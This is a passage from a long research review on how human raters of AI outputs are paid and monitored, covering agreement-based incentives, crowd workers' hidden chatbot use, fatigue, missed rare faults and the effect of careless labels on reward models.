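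The group's error fell slightly, but this may have been an accident of what the students saw. A few enormous guesses had inflated the plain average, which was 838 for the murder question, while the correct answer was 198. Most students guess too low on such questions, so the inflated average pulled them in the right direction.

Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues (2019), in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, compared rewarding people for the accuracy of their own answers with rewarding them for the accuracy of their group's average. They asked 141 people, in groups of four to eight, to mark places on a map of London, such as the area where most of the city's Korean residents live. Everyone answered twice, and on some questions they saw the group's average position before the second answer. The rewards were entries in a prize draw.

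When people were rewarded for their own accuracy, seeing the average answer drew their answers together and made the group less accurate. There was little sign of either effect when they were rewarded for the group's accuracy. The main text reports the effects within each scheme but no direct test of the difference between the schemes, so the contrast is less certain than it looks. Still, the first result suggests that a bonus for individual accuracy gives raters a reason to copy if they can see each other's answers.

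Seeing other answers doesn't always do harm. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the combination of how much a few people dominate the exchange and how the first guesses are spread out.

People also copy ratings when nobody pays them. In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied a news site where readers vote on each other's comments. Over five months, they randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments, according to MIT News. Artificially favourable ratings made further favourable ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average. Readers tended to correct the artificially unfavourable ones. If AI raters behave the same way, an undeserved "looks fine" is more likely to spread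 than an undeserved complaint, even though missing a problem is the worse mistake in a safety check.

Platforms can easily prevent this kind of copying by hiding other answers until a rater has submitted their own. Copying is harder to prevent when a reviewer's job is to check a colleague's label, unless the reviewer labels the item before seeing the colleague's label.

### Paying raters to agree

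Hiding other raters' answers doesn't help if raters can guess them and their pay or position depends on matching them. He and colleagues used agreement to help monitor their workers. After each batch, they reviewed the 30 workers who agreed least with the majority, as well as those who did worst on a few abstracts that a researcher had labelled by hand and those who used the rare label "other" most often. They barred workers whose labels looked consistently wrong. Because a person read the labels first, no one was barred for disagreement alone. But raters who suspect they are being ranked by agreement still have a reason to give the answer they expect from the majority.

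The trouble with paying for agreement shows up in a small example. Two independent raters are each right 75% of the time on a yes-or-no item. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the chance of a match is

$$0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 0.625$$

Two idle raters who always say "yes" match on every item. If an employer paid each rater a dollar per match, the idle raters would earn a dollar an item, while careful raters would earn 62.5 cents on average.

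When most items have the same correct answer, paying raters to match each other can reward someone who gives that answer every time, even if everyone else is careful. Suppose that "yes, this answer is safe" is correct for 90% of items, and that careful raters are right 75% of the time on both safe and unsafe answers. A careful rater then says "yes" to 70% of items (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25), so someone who always says "yes" matches a careful rater 70% of the time. Two careful raters match only 62.5% of the time. Paying for the share of right answers has the same fault, because always saying "yes" is right 90% of the time but misses the 10% of items that the employer wants raters to find.

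Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, proposed a repair. It deducts the agreement one would expect from two raters' general habits, which the employer estimates from items they did not share. Let *f*<sub>1</sub> and *f*<sub>2</sub> be the shares of those other items to which each rater said "yes". The score for a shared item is

$$\text{score} = M - \bigl[f_1 f_2 + (1-f_1)(1-f_2)\bigr]$$

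where *M* is 1 if the two raters match and 0 if they don't. Two careful raters facing balanced items each say "yes" half the time, so the deduction is 0.5 and the expected score is 0.625 − 0.5 = 0.125. Two raters who always say "yes" get 1 − 1 = 0.

| How the two raters behave | Chance of a match, "yes" correct for 50% of items | Average score | Chance of a match, "yes" correct for 90% of items | Average score |
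|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 62.5% | 0.125 | 62.5% | 0.045 |
| One careful, one always says "yes" | 50% | 0 | 70% | 0 |
| Both always say "yes" | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

Dasgupta and Ghosh prove that if everyone else works carefully and answers honestly, a rater does best by doing the same, as long as the employer pays enough per point to cover the effort. They also prove that no other stable pattern of behaviour earns the raters more, so raters have no reason to all stop making an effort. The proofs cover yes-or-no items with a right answer and raters who don't know who their partner is.

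The score rewards care only weakly when one answer is almost always correct. If "yes" is correct for 99% of items, careful raters average about 0.005 points an item, compared with 0.125 on balanced items, so the employer has to pay about 25 times as much per point to reward the same care. Luck also affects scores a great deal. On balanced items, a careful rater scores +0.5 for a match and −0.5 for a mismatch, so their average settles near 0.125 only over many items.

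A bigger problem is that, in the model, a rater who makes no effort gives answers unrelated to the item, while real raters can take shortcuts that depend on it. Suppose two raters always prefer the longer of two chatbot answers, and the longer one is on the left half the time. They match on every item, and each picks the left-hand answer half the time, so the deduction is 0.5 and they score 0.5. That is four times what careful raters earn. One rater who takes the shortcut among careful colleagues gains much less, so the scheme fails mainly when the shortcut is common. Two raters who ask the same chatbot for its verdict, and get the same reply as each other on every item, would also score 0.5.

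An older scheme, peer prediction, by Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, treats a rater's answer as a forecast of what another rater will say and rewards it with a proper scoring rule. To set the payments, the employer must know in advance how common each answer is and how reliably raters recognise it. Dasgupta and Ghosh object that the scheme treats raters' accuracy as fixed, when in crowd work it depends on effort. Raters can also earn more by all saying "good", or all saying "bad", than by telling the truth, and once they do, no rater can gain by being the only one to change answers.

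The Bayesian truth serum needs less advance knowledge. Raters give their own answer and predict how others will answer, and answers that turn out to be more common than predicted score higher. But its guarantee holds only with very many raters per item, which would be expensive for an AI developer with many thousands of items. A later version works for small groups, but according to Dasgupta and Ghosh, raters can earn the maximum by all giving the same answer.

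Both schemes can be used where no right answer exists, because they are only meant to get raters to report what they think. Paying raters simply for agreeing with each other works badly there. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Humans Help LLMs* that raters may legitimately prefer different answers. If 70% of raters prefer one condolence letter, someone who prefers the other matches a random colleague 30% of the time by answering honestly and 70% of the time by choosing the majority's letter. If all the raters reason like this, the labels will be unanimous even though the raters' preferences were split 70 to 30.

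These guarantees are proved for raters who work out which behaviour pays best, and few people clicking through comparisons will do that. There is some encouraging evidence from Mechanical Turk, where Shaw and colleagues and Ho and colleagues both raised workers' accuracy by tying pay to peers' answers. But Ho and colleagues' workers were proofreading, and they couldn't easily mark the same spelling mistakes as strangers without reading the article. Raters comparing two chatbot answers could easily match each other without reading carefully, for example by favouring length, neat formatting or a confident tone.

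### Asking the same chatbot

In June 2023, about half a year after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to condense a medical abstract into about 100 words (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). They trained a program to tell ChatGPT's summaries from older human ones, and recorded whether workers typed or pasted their text. The program flagged 15 of the 46 summaries at a strict threshold and 21 at a looser one, so they estimated that 33–46% of workers used AI. It flagged none of the five summaries typed without any pasting, so false alarms were probably rare. The estimate is rough because the study had only 44 workers, and it may not apply to tasks less suited to a chatbot than summarising.

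The following month, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023) tried a similar task with 168 workers on Prolific, a platform used mainly by researchers. Summaries written with AI were good but more alike than those written without it. Asking workers not to use AI, or making it less convenient to use, reduced AI use but did not end it.

More recent estimates vary. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* examined the keystrokes of 928 people in three Prolific studies between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text they could not have typed themselves, despite measures to deter them. In a 2025 survey by Zhang and colleagues, 34% of Prolific participants said they had used AI for open-ended questions. The first figure covers particular studies, while the second relies on people's own accounts of their habits. The keystroke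 method would miss anyone who retypes a chatbot's answer.

Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers between August 2025 and March 2026 for *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026). Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed AI use. Unusually fast work had alerted 28 of those 44, and similar answers from different workers had alerted 14. Six had kept the suspect answers in their data without any special treatment. The 100 researchers' work overlaps with AI feedback, because 58 had used crowd workers to evaluate model outputs and 38 had collected data to train models.

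These figures are all for written answers and may not apply to preference labels. A rater who asks a chatbot which of two answers is better, then clicks the one it picks, leaves no text to inspect.

Using a chatbot may well make an individual rater more accurate. In 2025, the people whose keystrokes gave them away scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher than the others. Gold questions would not catch such workers, and an accuracy bonus would go to them first. But when raters copy a chatbot, the employer gains less from combining their labels. The majority of nine independent people who are each right only 75% of the time is right 95% of the time, whereas if all nine pass on the verdict of a chatbot that is right 85% of the time, their majority is also right 85% of the time. As Veselovsky and colleagues note, an employer who wants a chatbot's opinion can ask it directly, probably for less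 money.

### Do piece rates and time limits cause it?

A piece rate gives workers a motive to use AI. Veselovsky and colleagues expected each summary to take about four minutes, so their piece rate worked out to $15 an hour. A worker who pasted in a chatbot's summary in one minute would earn the equivalent of $60 an hour. Hourly pay removes this motive unless workers must also meet a throughput target.

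Everyone in Veselovsky and colleagues' experiment earned the same $1 per summary, so it can't show whether hourly workers would have used AI less. The researchers assumed that money motivated workers to use AI, but did not test this. The later estimates of AI use don't compare pay schemes either.

In *The Effects of Compensation Structures on Large Language Model Adoption*, Han and Yi (2026) gave 289 students in Beijing three office-type tasks and randomly assigned them to a fixed payment for passing an easy standard, a payment that rose with their score, or a tournament that paid by rank. Of these students, 208 could consult a built-in chatbot for 0.25 yuan per task. Students on fixed pay used the chatbot in 44.8% of tasks. Those paid by score used it about 15 percentage points more, and those in the tournament about 11 points more, though the tournament result is less certain.

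The experiment shows that people turn to AI more when more money depends on the result, which would apply to an accuracy bonus as much as to a piece rate. It did not test piece rates, because pay depended on scored performance, and only one task also rewarded speed. The students also had permission to use the chatbot, unlike many crowd workers.

One of the tasks resembled preference labelling. Students had five minutes to judge which video in each of 12 pairs had attracted more views online, and to give a short reason each time. They felt far more time pressure than on the other tasks, yet they used the chatbot least, in 31% of cases, and the pay scheme made no clear difference to how often they used it. Han and Yi think this is because a chatbot is not much help in predicting what will be popular. When students corrected a news article, a task that suits a chatbot well, payment by score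 raised chatbot use from 47% to 68%. Comparing AI answers is probably more like correcting the article, and a chatbot that does the task well can appeal to people even when they aren't in a hurry.

In the tournament, the pay had less influence on students who worried that the chatbot would make everyone's answers alike. Han and Yi treat this as only suggestive, but it fits the evidence from forecasting contests, where people who want to beat their rivals have a reason to differ from them.

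Employers can also supply the AI's answer themselves and ask raters to confirm or correct it. Han and Yi describe an experiment by Greiner and colleagues (2026), who found that people relied more on algorithmic advice under performance pay or in a tournament than under fixed pay. Relying on good advice is reasonable, but raters who check an AI's labels are there to catch its mistakes.

Two trials registered in 2026 address the question more directly. In one, *Measuring Economic Determinants of AI Use in Online Data Markets*, Kuruvila, Naidu and Song (2026) plan to recruit about 3,000 people on Prolific for tasks that include data labelling. They will randomly vary the basic fee, the bonus, the technical barriers to using AI and the penalties for using it. The trial is due to run until the end of December 2026. It should show whether higher fees or bonuses change how often people use AI, but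 the published design doesn't compare pay per item with pay per hour.

In *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, Chupak, Loeb and Makowsky (2026) ask people to count objects in pictures and pay them 25 cents per correct answer. For some pictures, an AI suggests a count that is right two thirds of the time. Wrong answers cost 12.5, 25 or 37.5 cents, depending on the group. Someone who accepted every suggestion without counting would earn an average of about 12.5 cents an item with the smallest penalty and 4 cents with the largest. The trial had no results when the researchers last updated its entry in September 2026. It can show whether larger penalties change how much people rely on the AI, but it can't isolate the effect of the time limit, which is the same for everyone.

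## Do raters tire, and does pay by volume make it worse?

Most of the crowdsourcing experiments on pay lasted less than an hour, but people who rate AI outputs may do the same kind of task for months. Over that time, fatigue is easy to confuse with other effects. People tire during a session and recover with rest, but their standards may also drift over weeks. Practice makes them faster, which can look like carelessness in a log of their times. People who check long runs of good items also tend to miss the rare bad one, even when they are rested.

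### Mechanical Turk workers over nine months

In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) expected long-term workers to wear out. They analysed about nine million labels from Mechanical Turk. Workers described parts of photographs, wrote questions and answers about them, or checked whether other workers' questions and answers were right. The fee per task came to about $6 an hour. Workers had at least an hour to finish tasks that took three or four minutes, so they were under no time pressure.

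The table covers workers who completed at least 100 tasks. Other workers' majority vote decided what was accurate.

| Task | Period | Workers | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describing images | 9 months | 657 | 97.9% | 96.6% |
| Writing questions and answers | 3 months | 128 | 88.4% | 87.5% |
| Checking questions and answers | 3 months | 177 | 88.1% | 89.0% |

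Hata and colleagues put the average fall at 1.5%, a little more than these figures imply, and it was not statistically significant. The busiest 1% of image describers each worked the equivalent of about 45 eight-hour days.

Workers who checked answers also got faster, from 4.5 seconds an item to under 3.4. Those who wrote image descriptions or questions became slightly more repetitive. About 7% of the describers and 2% of the question writers ended up submitting much the same sentences for almost every picture. The sentences were true, so the accuracy figures don't show this kind of minimal effort. A rater who has to justify each preference could also start reusing sentences.

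Hata and colleagues suggest that accuracy held steady because workers "may be opting out or breaking whenever they feel tired", but they did not measure breaks. They compared each person's first tasks with their last, whenever those took place, so someone who tired every evening and recovered every morning would show no decline. The data also leave out people who wore out before their hundredth task. They are therefore good evidence against a slow decline over months among people who stay, but weak evidence about tiredness within a session.

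Hata and colleagues then tested whether workers were doing only enough to get paid. They asked 1,134 workers to check image descriptions and rejected work from anyone whose accuracy on gold questions fell below a minimum, which was 96% for some workers and 70% for others. About half of the workers at each minimum could see their own score. Average accuracy was between 93% and 95% in all four groups, with no significant difference. Workers who could see that 70% was enough still averaged 93.6%. The strict standard mainly affected who stayed. Of the 267 workers who could see their score and needed 96%, 200 stopped after falling below it.

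This seems to contradict Ho and colleagues, whose proofreaders found fewer mistakes when they knew that finding a few was enough. But the tasks differ in how much effort helps. Proofreaders find more mistakes by reading longer, while Hata and colleagues deliberately made their gold questions so obvious that even a tired or half-attentive worker gets them right, such as "a very tall sailboat" for a picture of a woman in a white dress.

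### Three students and 3,500 tweets

In a much smaller study, *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Their agreement fell steeply, from 92 in the first batch of 500 tweets to 60 in the seventh, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is what random clicking would produce.

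The students also sped up, from about 20 seconds a tweet in training to under 9. But most of the speedup came early, while agreement was still high, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They spent at least as long on the tweets they disagreed about as on the others.

Abdulmumin and colleagues see signs of "autopilot" in two of the students, who increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. Randomly shuffling the final labels would give runs of about 1.6, so this is weak evidence at best. The later batches also coincided with tests and assignment deadlines.

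The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet. Agreement was 98 when all three labelled it within a minute, and 65 when more than a day separated the first label from the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues link the longer gaps to the students' busier timetable. Students who labelled the same tweet in the same minute may also have been sitting together and talking. In that case, the early agreement was partly copying, and agreement fell when they began to work alone.

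A rater's standards can also change from one day to the next without any sign of tiredness. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked which uses of a stock sentence pattern in research papers annoyed them. One marked 5.6% of recent items in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, on a different day, but the rate stayed flat within each batch. The second batch came after the first had been analysed, so that person may have become more alert to the pattern.

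### Practice, haste and tiredness in the same log

A platform that records only how long raters take can't easily tell practice from haste. A standard model in psychology, the drift-diffusion model, shows why. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use it to estimate how strongly raters prefer an answer from how quickly they choose it. In the model, a person comparing two answers gathers noisy evidence until it favours one of them by a set amount, *b*, and then clicks. The evidence builds up at an average rate *v*. The chance of choosing the answer that the evidence favours on average, and the average time taken, are

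$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2bv}}, \qquad \text{time} = \frac{b}{v}\tanh(bv)$$

The first formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with 2*bv* as the difference in scores. Suppose practice raises *v*, tiredness lowers it, and a rater who hurries chooses a smaller *b*. The numbers below are invented.

| Rater | *v* | *b* | Time, compared with a fresh rater | Chooses the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh | 1 | 1 | 100% | 88% |
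| Practised | 1.5 | 1 | 79% | 95% |
| Hurried | 1 | 0.86 | 79% | 85% |
| Tired, no time limit | 0.75 | 1 | 111% | 82% |
| Tired, kept to the usual pace | 0.75 | 0.94 | 100% | 80% |

The practised rater works as fast as the hurried one but has become better at the task, while the hurried rater has become worse. A tired rater who is allowed to take longer slows down, which a manager could notice. Under a throughput target, the same rater keeps up the usual pace but makes slightly more mistakes, and the log looks normal. The model leaves out much of the work, such as rereading the guidelines or looking up a dose, but it may explain why speed predicted agreement so poorly among the Setswana students.

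### Breaks, and who controls the pace

If tired workers protect their accuracy by resting, breaks ought to help. Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, using nine groups of 30 workers on Mechanical Turk. Each group did one of three tasks, with at least an hour's work available. Some workers occasionally got a break, either a comic to read or a small gamble with their earnings, and others got none. Total pay was the same with or without breaks.

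Both kinds of break, the comic and the gamble, persuaded people to rate more Wikipedia articles. Only the comic persuaded people to do more work when the task was merging database entries. In a quick picture identification task, the gamble drove people away, perhaps because it took more thought than the work. Accuracy was slightly higher with breaks. The difference was not statistically significant, but groups of 30 are too small to rule out a modest benefit.

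*Comparing Relaxation Versus Mastery Microbreak Activity* did find that people performed better after a short break than people who had none. The experiment randomly assigned 127 people to a 40-second break in the middle of a monotonous task and 72 to no break. Breaks that set people a small challenge took their minds off the work more than relaxing breaks did, but this did not explain the differences in performance between the two kinds.

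These results make it plausible that control over pace matters more than the unit of pay, because a rater on a piece rate can stop when tired, while an hourly rater under a timer, like those on the Google contracts, has to carry on. The workers Hata and colleagues studied were paid by the task, chose their own hours and maintained their accuracy for months. The same paper also cites US Air Force research in which airmen's mental performance kept deteriorating during long mandatory shifts. But the role of control is an inference, because airmen and photo labellers differ in many other ways, and neither study varied workers' control over their time while holding the work and the pay constant.

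Being free to stop also helps raters less than it might seem. A break costs a piece-rate worker money, and the Venezuelan labeller who earns as little as 5 cents a task can't afford many. If tasks arrive unpredictably, a worker who stops may lose them to someone else. People also misjudge how much rest they need, according to research on data entry that Hata and colleagues cite, and their work can suffer after breaks that were too short.

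Plain hourly pay without a timer lets people rest without losing pay. In Mao and colleagues' planet-hunting experiment, workers paid by the minute were idle more than those paid per graph, yet more accurate. Some of that idle time may have been rest. The sessions lasted an hour at most, so the experiment can't show whether the gap in accuracy widens as people tire. Pay by volume and hourly pay with a strict target probably both make fatigue worse when they discourage breaks, but none of these studies measures either effect.

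### Missing the rare fault

A rater who monitors a good chatbot may see dozens of safe answers for each unsafe one. Psychologists have studied searches for rare targets by having people look for weapons in X-rays of luggage or tumours in medical scans. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* describes an artificial luggage task in which reducing the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the proportion of targets that people missed. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most one item in ten contains one, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*.

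This could happen because people become worse at telling good items from bad, as they would if they were tiring, or because they demand stronger evidence before calling an item bad. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications to separate the two explanations. When targets were rare, people's threshold for reporting one rose by a large amount, 1.8 standard deviations, but their ability to tell targets from other items did not change significantly. The estimate of 1.8 is probably too high, because small studies reported the biggest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible results had usable data.

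The higher threshold may be a sensible response to the odds. Suppose each answer gives a rater a feeling of suspicion, which averages 0 for safe answers and 2 for unsafe ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. If a share *p* of answers is unsafe, the rater gets the most items right by flagging everything above

$$k = 1 + \frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When half the answers are unsafe, the best threshold, *k*, is 1 and the rater misses 16% of them. When 5% are unsafe, *k* rises to about 2.5 and the rater misses 68% of them, but judges 96% of all items correctly. Keeping the threshold at 1 would catch far more unsafe answers but reduce overall accuracy to 84%. An accuracy bonus that counts every item equally therefore rewards even an alert rater for missing most of the unsafe answers. Paying 19 times as much for a correct verdict on an unsafe answer as for one on a safe answer would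 bring the best threshold back to 1. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, though how often a target appeared affected them more than the reward for finding it.

*How one block of trials influences the next* (Wolfe, 2022) studied people using a phone app to label medical images and compete for cash prizes, a setting close to paid rating. The 803 participants judged whether skin marks were moles or melanomas, in blocks of 80 images. When the app told them after each image whether they were right, they missed more melanomas if 20% of the images showed one than if 50% did. The effect appeared even in people's first block, so long hours can't be the cause. It disappeared without feedback. Caruso and colleagues also found bigger shifts in studies with feedback after every item, probably because the feedback keeps reminding people how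 rare the targets are.

AI raters seldom get immediate feedback, so laboratory figures may overstate how much more they miss when targets are rare. But radiologists seldom get it either, and *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* reports that they missed more cancers in their ordinary clinic, where about 1% of cases had one, than in a laboratory session where cancers were common. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no such increase in misses on a fairly easy task.

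Attention still plays a part. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's thoughts strayed while they searched, and concluded that mind wandering is the main reason people miss rare targets (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*). A bored rater may therefore miss faults for a different reason from a rater who has learned to expect few of them.

It is unclear whether giving raters more time would help. Caruso and colleagues found no significant difference between studies with and without time limits, although they warn that tasks with strict limits also tend to be simpler. Making people respond more slowly didn't help in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and others, but a forced delay did help in another experiment that Caruso and colleagues cite. Wolfe's team had more success when they interrupted long stretches without feedback with short bursts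 of frequent targets and feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms. An employer could copy this by occasionally giving safety raters a batch full of known faults, but would have to accept more wrongly rejected answers.

### Preference labels over a session

There is very little direct evidence on how preference labels change during a session. Echenique and colleagues note that the standard datasets don't yet record response times.

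The closest data come from *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), in which seven people each compared 60 pairs of short stories written by AI. To look for fatigue, the researchers plotted how long each person took on successive pairs. The fastest person took a median of 108 seconds to compare two stories of about 500 words each, and the slowest took 418. The researchers kept the fastest person's ratings, partly because the pace stayed steady and partly because this person was a professional with an English degree. Excluding those ratings changed the overall results by less than two percentage points. But a steady pace doesn't show steady judgement, since a tired rater with a target to meet can keep up the pace by taking less care. The study does not report whether choices became less reliable towards the end.

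Fatigue would also be hard to detect because preference labels are unreliable to begin with. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of chatbot answers twice, three days apart. They preferred the same answer both times in 68% of 75 comparisons. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one answer "much" better and 59% when they had called it "slightly" better.

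If every rater had a settled preference and sometimes misreported it at random, 68% agreement would mean an error in one label out of five. If tiredness raised the error rate to one in four, a fresh judgement and a tired one would agree 65% of the time. A researcher would need about 3,900 repeated comparisons in each condition to tell 65% from 68% with reasonable confidence. A company with raters' logs could easily collect that many, but a study with seven or ten people can't.

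### Strain that pushes raters the same way

Random errors largely cancel out over many labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stress might have a worse effect by shifting many raters' preferences in the same direction. They suggest that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that offer immediate comfort and unconditional approval, especially when the user is in distress.

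In their model, a share *f* of the labels comes from strained raters, and strain changes the chance of preferring the comforting answer by *δ*. The overall preference becomes

$$\bar{p} = p_0 + f\delta$$

where *p*<sub>0</sub> is what unstrained raters would choose. If a fifth of the labels come from strained raters and strain adds 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53 to 47. Collecting more labels under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, which could then pass into a reward model.

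These numbers are illustrative. The paper proposes a hypothesis and a plan for testing it, but reports no measured effect. Its evidence of strain comes mostly from content moderators and safety labellers, who see violent and abusive material, and the paper acknowledges that there is little direct evidence about people who compare answers. The direction of the shift is also a guess, since a tired rater might just as well prefer the shorter answer.

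The paper predicts that raters prefer comforting answers more strongly the more distressing content they have seen. Testing this requires records that companies keep private. The other four predictions concern how finished models respond, which also depends on the developer's aims and the rest of the training. The planned pilot would compare three stages of one open model on 200 prompts. GPT-4o rather than people supplied the preference ratings for that model's new comparisons, so the pilot could check whether the proposed measures of comforting language work, but not whether strained raters caused that language.

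There is some evidence that unreliable labels can lean in one direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two sets of human feedback and found that, for 18.6% of prompts, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful. The study did not measure tiredness or stress, and removing those raters also removed any real opinions they held.

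## What do careless labels do to the model trained on them?

The simplest kind of carelessness is a coin toss. Liu and colleagues describe a rater who judges a pair of answers properly with probability *h* and otherwise clicks at random. If a careful rater would prefer answer A with probability *p*, the chance that the label favours A is

$$\tilde{p} = hp + \frac{1-h}{2}$$

For *p* = 0.8 and *h* = 0.7, this is 0.56 + 0.15 = 0.71. About half of random clicks match the answer the rater would have chosen with care, so someone who clicks at random on 30% of pairs gives a different label from a careful rater on only about 15% of them.

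### What random clicking changes

Subtracting one half from both sides of the formula gives

$$\tilde{p} - \tfrac{1}{2} = h\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

As long as *h* is above zero, the answer that careful raters prefer still gets the higher score, but by a smaller margin. The table shows how the gap between the two scores in the Bradley–Terry formula shrinks when *h* is 0.7.

| Careful raters who prefer A | Labels that favour A | True score gap | Gap the labels imply |
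|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| 80% | 71% | 1.39 | 0.90 |
| 95% | 81.5% | 2.94 | 1.48 |
| 99% | 84.3% | 4.60 | 1.68 |

Careless labels shrink the largest gaps between answers' scores the most, because no answer can win more than 85% of the labels if 30% of clicks are random. Suppose careful raters reject a clumsy answer 80% of the time and one that recommends a lethal dose 99% of the time. A model trained on their labels should score the lethal answer more than three times as far behind its rival as the clumsy one, but a model trained on the careless labels would score it less than twice as far behind.

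In standard RLHF, halving every score gap has the same effect on the chatbot as doubling the penalty for moving away from its starting point. Random clicking therefore mostly makes the chatbot learn the right things too weakly. A developer who notices can lower the penalty, and one who knows *h* can solve the formula for *p*. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) flips 20% or 40% of the labels in public datasets to compare several training methods meant to cope with wrong labels.

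All this assumes, as Liu and colleagues do for simplicity, that raters are equally careless about every item. Real raters probably skim long answers more than short ones. Imagine that raters compare answers A and B with a third answer, C, but never with each other. Careful raters would prefer A to C 90% of the time and B to C 70% of the time. But A is long and tedious, so raters judge it properly only 30% of the time, compared with 90% for B, and guess the rest of the time. The labels then show A beating C 62% of the time and B beating C 68% of the time. A reward model trained on these labels would score B above A, even though careful raters would choose A over B 79% of the time according to the Bradley–Terry formula.

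Even purely random labels can reverse a ranking if they are more common for some items than for others. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) tries to address this by using features of the text to estimate a separate chance of error for each pair.

### More labels or better ones?

If errors are random, an employer can make up for them by buying more labels. To see how many, count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. If labels are right with probability *q*, the total for *n* labels averages *n*(2*q* − 1) and varies by chance by roughly √*n*. Squaring the ratio of the average to the variation gives *n*(2*q* − 1)², so each label contributes about (2*q* − 1)² of information, which is zero if raters guess at random (*q* = 1/2).

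Suppose a rater can produce either six careful labels an hour, of which 75% are right, or fifteen quick ones, of which 65% are right. These numbers are invented.

| | Six careful labels an hour | Fifteen quick labels an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Information per label | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Information per hour | 1.50 | 1.35 |
| Employer's cost per unit of information at $15 an hour | $10.00 | $11.11 |
| Employer's cost per unit of information at $1 a label | $4.00 | $11.11 |
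| Rater's earnings per hour at $1 a label | $6 | $15 |

If a rater hurries, an employer who pays by the hour loses only a tenth of the information, while one who pays by the label loses almost two thirds of what the same money could have bought. A rater paid by the label also earns two and a half times as much by hurrying.

The rule (2*q* − 1)² is approximate. A more exact version divides it by 4*q*(1 − *q*), which gives 2.0 units an hour for the careful rater and 1.5 for the quick one. But the quick rater would come out ahead if quick labels were right 70% of the time instead of 65%, because fifteen of them would then provide 2.4 units by the approximate rule, compared with the careful rater's 1.5. Hurrying raters makes sense on tasks where extra time adds little accuracy, such as those with handwriting and accented speech in Ho and colleagues' experiments.

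Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied when it is more useful to get another label for an old example than to label a new one. They took 12 datasets with known answers, made some labels wrong at random and trained simple classifiers on the result. On a mushroom dataset, with 100 examples and labels that were right 60% of the time, extra labels for the same examples improved the classifier more than labels for new ones. With 50 examples and labels that were right 80% of the time, labeling new examples helped more.

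Buying several labels per item makes more sense when the items themselves cost money. When an example cost three times as much as a label and labels were right 60% of the time, buying five labels per example beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. In AI feedback, a chatbot can produce another pair of answers for very little money, but a hard medical question from a specialist is expensive, and giving it a single hurried label would be wasteful.

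Which examples get relabelled also matters. Sheng and colleagues averaged 79.5% accuracy when they relabelled examples whose existing labels and classifier predictions were both uncertain, and 73.7% when they spread the extra labels evenly.

Majority voting is a fairly wasteful way to combine labels. Five quick labels that are each right 65% of the time produce a majority that is right 76% of the time, about as good as one careful label. But a quick rater who gives fifteen labels an hour produces only three such majorities, while a careful rater produces six labels of about the same quality. Majority voting also ignores the difference between a 5–0 result and a 3–2 result. Sheng and colleagues found that training the classifier on both labels, weighted to reflect the split, did at least as well as majority voting when labels were poor.

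Krishna, Hata and colleagues (2016) make the best argument for speed in *Embracing Error to Enable Rapid Crowdsourcing*. They showed Mechanical Turk workers a stream of pictures, each for a tenth of a second, and asked them to press a key whenever they saw a target, such as a dog. People typically react about 0.4 seconds late, after several more pictures have passed, and at this speed they miss some targets. Each worker saw the pictures in a different random order, so a program that allowed for the delay could identify which pictures several workers had reacted to.

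Five fast workers spent a combined half second on each picture, and 97% of the pictures they picked out were correct. Three workers at normal speed took a combined 5.1 seconds per picture to reach the same 97%. The five fast workers found fewer of the targets, 81% compared with 96%, but ten fast workers also found 96%, in a fifth of the normal working time. The method also worked on text. Two workers who had two seconds to look at each article of about 105 words were almost as precise at picking out a topic as three who took 14 seconds each, though they found 81% of the relevant articles instead of 94%.

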